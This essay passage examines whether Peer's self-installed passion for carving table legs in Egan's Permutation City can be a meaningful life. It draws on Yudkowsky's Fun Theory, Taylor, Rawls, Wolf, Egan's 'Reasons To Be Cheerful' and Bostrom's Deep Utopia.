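It seems odd to reject a desire because someone chose it if we would accept the same desire when it came about by accident. Nobody chooses to be born with a taste for sugar, and a person may love woodwork only because their grandfather had a shed. But how a desire came about may affect what we can learn from it. If someone tries many hobbies and keeps coming back to woodwork, that is some evidence that it has something to offer them. Peer's enthusiasm isn't evidence of this kind, because the exoself could have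 made him just as enthusiastic about almost anything. Carving might still be good for him, but he can't conclude that from enjoying it.

### Edits that nobody wants to undo

In *Changing Emotions*, another of the Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky calls new emotions a fine and desirable future, but he thinks people underestimate how hard and dangerous they would be to create. His main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, with a woman's brain as well as a woman's body. Yudkowsky argues that the new brain would have to keep the old circuits too, or she couldn't make sense of his memories. A transgender commenter objected that he was assuming gendered behaviour is wired into the brain at birth. Yudkowsky also asks why any plan the man made to change back after a week should bind the person he has become, and this question doesn't depend on that assumption.

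This is why he thinks emotions are among the most dangerous things to edit: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." He also warns against replacing emotions at random, since most random replacements would leave people caring about something arbitrary.

Peer's vocations are random, but he has a safeguard against getting stuck with a bad one. The exoself will change his vocation when the time comes, however much he loves table legs by then. The safeguard is imperfect, because he could presumably tell the exoself to leave him as he is. But he expects to abandon the workshop and doesn't seem to mind, which suggests that he still cares more about the arrangement than about any one vocation. The edit that made him Peer had no such time limit, and it removed the misgivings that might have led him to reverse it.

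In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky writes that a mind that keeps getting smarter might eventually learn to edit its own source code, and could then "bliss itself out" if it chose to. He thinks handing people dangerous powers before they have grown into them is a different matter. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* reproduced a summary explaining that if tempting edits are always on offer, a single failure of resolve in a lifetime can leave someone with a permanent addiction or a badly edited brain.

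The risk grows the longer someone lives. Suppose someone has a one in a thousand chance each year of making a terrible edit that they will never undo. They would have about a 90% chance of avoiding such an edit for a century. Over seven thousand years, roughly the time Peer has spent in the City, that chance falls to 0.999^7000, or less than one in a thousand.

Kate's offer to Hawthorne, who was new to life as a Copy and in despair, looks quite like the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. But they argued for a long time before he accepted, so it wasn't a momentary lapse. He also had no time to grow into the power gradually, because he might otherwise have baled out.

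### Choosing what to like

Egan (1997) returned to rewritten desires in the short story *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, which has a much less comfortable narrator. At twelve, Mark has a brain tumour that produces large amounts of Leu-enkephalin, a natural chemical that signals happiness, which amounts to accidental wireheading. He beams at his weeping parents even though he understands that he may die. The treatment cures the cancer but also destroys the parts of his brain involved in pleasure, and he spends the next eighteen years unable to enjoy anything.

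At thirty he receives an artificial replacement for the missing tissue, based on records of about 4,000 dead men's brains, and he now enjoys everything that any of them enjoyed. Every meal is delicious and every face is beautiful, and when a researcher asks him to rate pieces of music out of 20, he gives each at least 18. His doctors had hoped that his own tastes would emerge from the mixture. When this doesn't happen, they give him imaginary sliders that control how much he likes each thing. On his first attempt, he lowers his rating of a piece by Beethoven from about 19 to 10, and the music no longer enchants him.

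Mark can't consult his present values the way Gandhi does, because on most subjects he has none. He was twelve when he last had tastes of his own. He therefore chooses on practical grounds, deciding to crave fruit and to want a lean body that he could achieve. He also keeps two rules from childhood, that he mustn't deceive himself or hurt anyone. But he notices that he could follow both rules while turning up his satisfaction with being alone and wanting nothing more, which is close to what Peer does in the workshop.

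Mark doesn't take this way out. While working in a bookshop, he turns his interest in other people right down, then raises it again for the next customer, a stranger called Julia. He has set limits in advance, because the higher the sliders go, the more he wants to raise them. His choice of Julia is almost as random as one of Peer's vocations, and they fall in love. He tells her how it happened, and she says that either of them could have chosen differently but they didn't. The next day, after thinking it over, she leaves him.

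He could make himself happy about this at once, but he leaves the controls alone and lets the grief pass on its own, knowing he could stop it. Even if the doctors took the sliders away, he thinks, he would never forget where his feelings had come from. By this point he has decided that life without happiness is unbearable, but that happiness isn't enough as an end in itself. Yudkowsky took Peer's workshop as a sign of how little Egan thought the future could offer, but the story suggests that Egan also worried about manufactured contentment.

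## Meaningful and trivial satisfaction

Around 1970, well before Egan wrote Permutation City, the philosophers Richard Taylor and John Rawls each described a man who gets complete satisfaction from work that achieves nothing. Neither was willing to say that the man he described was living badly.

### Taylor, Rawls and Wolf

In *Good and Evil* (1970), Taylor retold the myth of Sisyphus so that the gods take pity on him and give him a substance that makes him long to roll stones. The stones still roll back down, so his labour achieves no more than before, but he now spends eternity doing what he wants. In another version, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple out of them. This gives the work a point, but Taylor thought Sisyphus would face an eternity of boredom once he finished the temple. He concluded that the meaning of a life comes from within, from wanting to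 do what you are doing.

If Taylor's earlier view was right, there is nothing wrong with Peer's life. The exoself makes Peer want to do his task, as the gods did for Sisyphus, and will give him a new desire when the old one ends. But Taylor later changed his mind, arguing in *Time and Life's Meaning* (1987) that a meaningful life has to be creative. That would favour Peer's operas and theorems over his table legs.

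Rawls's example, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful, well-informed thought, so he had to say that counting grass is good for this man. The case surprised him because he thought people generally prefer activities that use more of their abilities, so that someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. He first looked for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to company. He accepted the conclusion only by assuming that the man enjoys nothing else and that there is no feasible way to change him.

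Peer doesn't meet that condition, because he can give himself a different passion whenever he likes. Carving may well be good for someone who can't love anything else, but Peer has the harder task of defending his decision to love it, or at least to let chance pick it for him.

Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that for your life to be meaningful, you have to love what you are doing and it has to be worth loving. She thinks Taylor's happy Sisyphus meets only the first condition. Either he is deluded and sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or the gods have dulled his mind so much that he can't see how futile it is.

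Neither description fits Peer very well. He was doing original mathematics just before he took up woodwork, and he knows that software chose the woodwork for him. In chapter 31, Egan writes that Peer has generated "a thousand arbitrary reasons to live", so Peer presumably doesn't think that table legs deserve his devotion. Wolf could still say that Peer's love is misplaced, because it doesn't respond to anything good in the carving. This objection seems close to what bothers most readers, but it requires a way to tell which activities are worth loving, and Wolf doesn't offer a general theory of that.

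### Swapping the table legs for group theory

Peer's earlier passion for group theory and his passion for woodwork both came from the exoself. He pursued both alone, and nobody else benefited from either. If mathematics still seems a better way to spend fifty years, the difference must lie in the activities themselves.

Most people would probably prefer the mathematics. Yudkowsky seems to, since he objects to the table legs and not to the theorems. But they may prefer it only because there is more to learn from group theory. In *Complex Novelty*, he imagines a mind that has used up all the deep insights and can only enjoy learning facts such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. If Peer spent fifty years multiplying pairs of numbers, his mathematics would be no better than carving table legs. A woodworker who kept inventing new kinds of joint would be doing something more worthwhile than either.

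Some readers of the post didn't share the preference for theorems. One was more horrified by an eternity of proving theorems that made life no easier than by an eternity of orgasms, and compared the theorem-prover to Sisyphus. For this reader, the point of studying the brain is to cure diseases and advance AI, so proving useless theorems is no better than carving table legs. Another suspected that the theory reflected its audience, and asked what a perfect world would be like for a professional golfer and whether the holes would have to be astronomical distances apart. Someone replied that game designers often explain fun as learning, and that people who hate mathematics may still love the moment of insight in a video game.

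The test doesn't show that isolation is harmless, since Peer was isolated in both vocations. Isolation probably matters more for some activities than others. A theorem is true whether or not anyone reads it, but a comic opera seems to need an audience that can laugh, and Peer's audiences were puppets. Company can also improve a dull activity. One commenter found it boring to run around hitting a tennis ball until there was an opponent of similar skill. If Kate took up a lathe and raced Peer to 200,000 table legs, the carving would be just as repetitive, but it would be a better way to spend their time.

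Farnell objects to the isolation far more than to the table legs. He calls Peer's attempt to create a whole society out of himself narcissistic, and says that Peer refuses to recognise the independent reality of other people. That criticism fits Peer's last scene, but it is less fair to the way he treats Kate. In chapter 24, Peer aches to make her happy but accepts that the choice is hers. As a stowaway, he also can't share his work with the Elysians, though it's stranger that he doesn't mind.

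It is hard to do anything useful in the City. When Yudkowsky said he might carve one table leg, a reader asked, "Not even four, so that you could then make a table?" Peer's 162,329 legs would be enough for 40,582 tables, but these would be of little use in a world where anyone can easily copy a table. The Elysians have a similar problem. At the town meeting, 307 people speak about whether to contact the species in their simulation, although any founder who dislikes the result can copy the whole simulation and do as they please with the copy.

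The debate matters anyway. The meeting votes to wait, Paul Durham makes contact in secret, and his visit triggers the disaster that cuts the City off from the rest of Elysium. But Peer has no vote, so he couldn't have changed anything by paying more attention.

An ordinary man who had loved turning table legs since childhood and had made 162,329 of them would sound eccentric and a little sad, but not horrifying. So the rewriting seems to make Peer's case worse. Yet the same rewriting gave Peer his love of group theory, and few people are horrified by that. A likely explanation is that Peer controls his desires and could have loved anything, so a trivial desire looks like a waste, while the ordinary man is stuck with his tastes, like Rawls's grass-counter.

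### Satisfied by definition

One commenter defended Peer, arguing that if he wires himself to get ultimate satisfaction from carving, then by definition he gets it, and no alternative that Yudkowsky might propose is more meaningful.

The first part is nearly a tautology, though the novel complicates even this, since Peer is disappointed when Kate won't come back to the workshop. The second part follows only if meaning is the same thing as satisfaction, which is roughly what Taylor believed in 1970.

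If meaning is satisfaction, Peer could make his life twice as meaningful by using his exoself to double his satisfaction with carving, even if he went on making the same legs in the same way. It seems more natural to say that he would be enjoying it twice as much. Pointing at the table legs again won't refute someone who accepts this consequence, but they do have to give up the distinction between meaning and satisfaction, which most people use all the time. Parents, for example, often describe a bad night with a sick child as meaningful, but hardly any of them would call it satisfying.

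### In defence of hobbies

Other readers thought Yudkowsky was too hard on simple pleasures. One knew a professor of mathematics who had made many archery bows and apparently still enjoyed it. The reader who asked about making a table wanted some respect for the pleasure of doing things "without having to justify the educational value of every action". The commenter who wanted whittling in utopia also expected plenty of people would still go running even if there were no races to win and nothing new to discover. Someone replied that fictional utopias often seem to work only because the author left out the kinds of people who wouldn't fit, and admitted they would probably have forgotten the whittlers.

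These readers are right that an activity can be worth doing even if it teaches you nothing. But a hobby is usually only one part of a life. The professor also has mathematics, and presumably colleagues, and he or someone else can shoot the bows. Carving, by contrast, is nearly all of Peer's life for as long as the vocation lasts.

Peer's best reply is that carving is only a small part of his life. If he has lived through seven thousand years in the City and spent fifty at the lathe, carving has taken up about 0.7% of that time. That is equivalent to seven months in an eighty-year life, and few people would be horrified if a friend took seven months off to whittle. This makes the table legs look like a much less serious problem. It also shifts the question to the other 99.3% of his life, and whether his vocations together amount to anything meaningful.

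### What else Peer does wrong

Yudkowsky ends *Complex Novelty* by saying that Peer is "doing more than one thing wrong" and that the essay has dealt only with novelty. He doesn't list the other mistakes, but readers can work out what they might be from *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series. It offers advice to authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live. About a third of the laws apply to Peer.

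| What the list recommends | Peer's life in the City |
|---|---|
| New experiences, preferably ones that teach you something | Plenty when a vocation begins, very little from one table leg to the next |
| Full use of the senses, body and brain | Woodwork occupies his senses and simulated body but hardly stretches his mind |
| Doing things yourself, with tools you understand | He does this well, since he designed the trees and turns the legs himself |
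| No vastly superior beings on your playing field | He is safe from them in his workshop |
| Improvements you look forward to without knowing exactly what they are | He doesn't know what his next vocation will be, but has no reason to expect it to be better |
| A life that keeps improving and makes you stronger | He moves from one passion to another without any clear progress |
| Episodes that connect and have long-term consequences | His vocations leave little behind except memories |
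| Dealing with other people's minds | He has puppets, and hasn't seen Kate for almost ten years |
| Changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small changes to minds | He changes his mind first, and often drastically |
| Caring about something besides yourself | He cares about Kate, and apparently nobody else |

Perhaps the most serious failure is that Peer's episodes don't connect, because better vocations wouldn't fix that. Yudkowsky says that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, however complex the games are. If the exoself had given Peer only group theory, opera and neuroscience, he would still have started over every century.

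A reader of the list objected that Yudkowsky seemed to assume nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to the next. Peer does carry some things over. His research on plant cells gave him the timber he carves, and sixty-seven years of studying the brain might have helped him edit his own. But he could connect his vocations far more than he does. He might write an opera about the brain, or look for new mathematics in how his trees grow.

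The list warns that tampering with minds is harder and ethically riskier than tampering with bodies or surroundings, but it does not rule it out. One of its two remedies for people who live alongside much more capable beings is to change those people's emotional makeup so that they don't mind being unnecessary. David Hawthorne did something close to this when he stopped caring about a world that no longer had any use for him.

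Passing or failing these tests also doesn't determine how good a life is. Kate lives without imposed passions and pays much more attention to other people, but she spends decades in aimless depression, and the tests provide no way to weigh her misery against Peer's isolation.

### Repairing a tugboat

*The Steampunk Aesthetic* (2018), an essay that draws on Fun Theory, describes manual work that does much better than Peer's. The author joined a crew of about six who planned to sail an old tugboat from Alaska to San Francisco. They first had to repair the engine, backup generator and much of the plumbing. The author knew nothing about plumbing and had to work out where the water was blocked by looking at the pipes and feeling which were warm. The plastic nuts under the sink needed a tool nobody could find, so the author made one by sawing grooves into a piece of pipe. After a week everyone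 was overworked and going slightly crazy, and the author was also trying to figure out how to help them.

According to the essay, much of this wasn't fun, but it was engaging in more ways than anything else the author had tried, and it was "the most human that I've ever felt". Peer's workshop has some of the same appeal, because he works with his hands on materials he understands completely. But his plumbing never breaks, he has no crew to look after, and he isn't trying to get anywhere. This suggests that Peer could stay a carpenter and have a much richer life if he built something difficult with other people.

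In a comment, the author wondered whether such challenges have to be impossible to skip, because an easy way out is a small temptation every time. Peer can skip anything in his world. He can remove the temptation to do so, as he removed hunger and tiredness on the skyscraper, but he can't easily give himself a boat that has to be mended.

### Purposes made to order

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people can reshape their own minds. He distinguishes feeling bored from doing something boring. Technology could abolish the feeling fairly easily, but that wouldn't make anybody's activities more interesting. Peer has abolished only the feeling of boredom while he is at the lathe.

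Bostrom also discusses artificial purposes, which people adopt, or even install in themselves, to have something to strive for. These can give someone a real reason to make an effort, because the goal may include a rule about how to reach it. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. Similarly, Peer could presumably fill his warehouse instantly by copying one leg, but he wants to have turned all 200,000 himself.

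Readers who discussed the book online disagreed about how far this could go. One argued that purposelessness is only a feeling, so future minds could be engineered to find everything they do purposeful. Another replied that such a mind would be Nietzsche's "last man", who lives in complacent comfort and believes he has invented happiness. The first asked whether anyone would turn down experiences that felt more deeply meaningful than people can now conceive. The second still objected to engineering away the feeling of purposelessness when people could be doing purposeful things.

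The critic has a point, because a sense of purpose can be mistaken in a way that enjoyment can't. Peer would be wrong if he felt that the fate of the City depended on his table legs, but finding them delightful doesn't commit him to any belief that could be false. He claims only the delight, which is easier to defend but less impressive.

*Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay on the ways AI might go badly, takes a harsher view of made-up purposes. It describes a future in which a powerful AI supports people while they invent increasingly elaborate games, largely to distract themselves from having no independent destiny. The essay's example is *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story in which an AI creates a circle of friends for each uploaded person. These friends are full people, but they exist to suit the person they accompany. Peer's offer to become a million people for Kate's sake is rather similar,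 and she objects mostly to what would happen to him.

Peer has more independence than the people in that future, because no AI chooses his games. He still relies on a City he can't influence, but in chapter 24 he tells Kate that she could launch a universe of her own and that he would go with her. She looks away, and he goes back to his table legs. When he proposes it again in chapter 31, after the City has stopped growing, he says it's what they should have done long ago. This is the closest he comes to regretting how he spent the time, though he has just pressed "clarity", so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.
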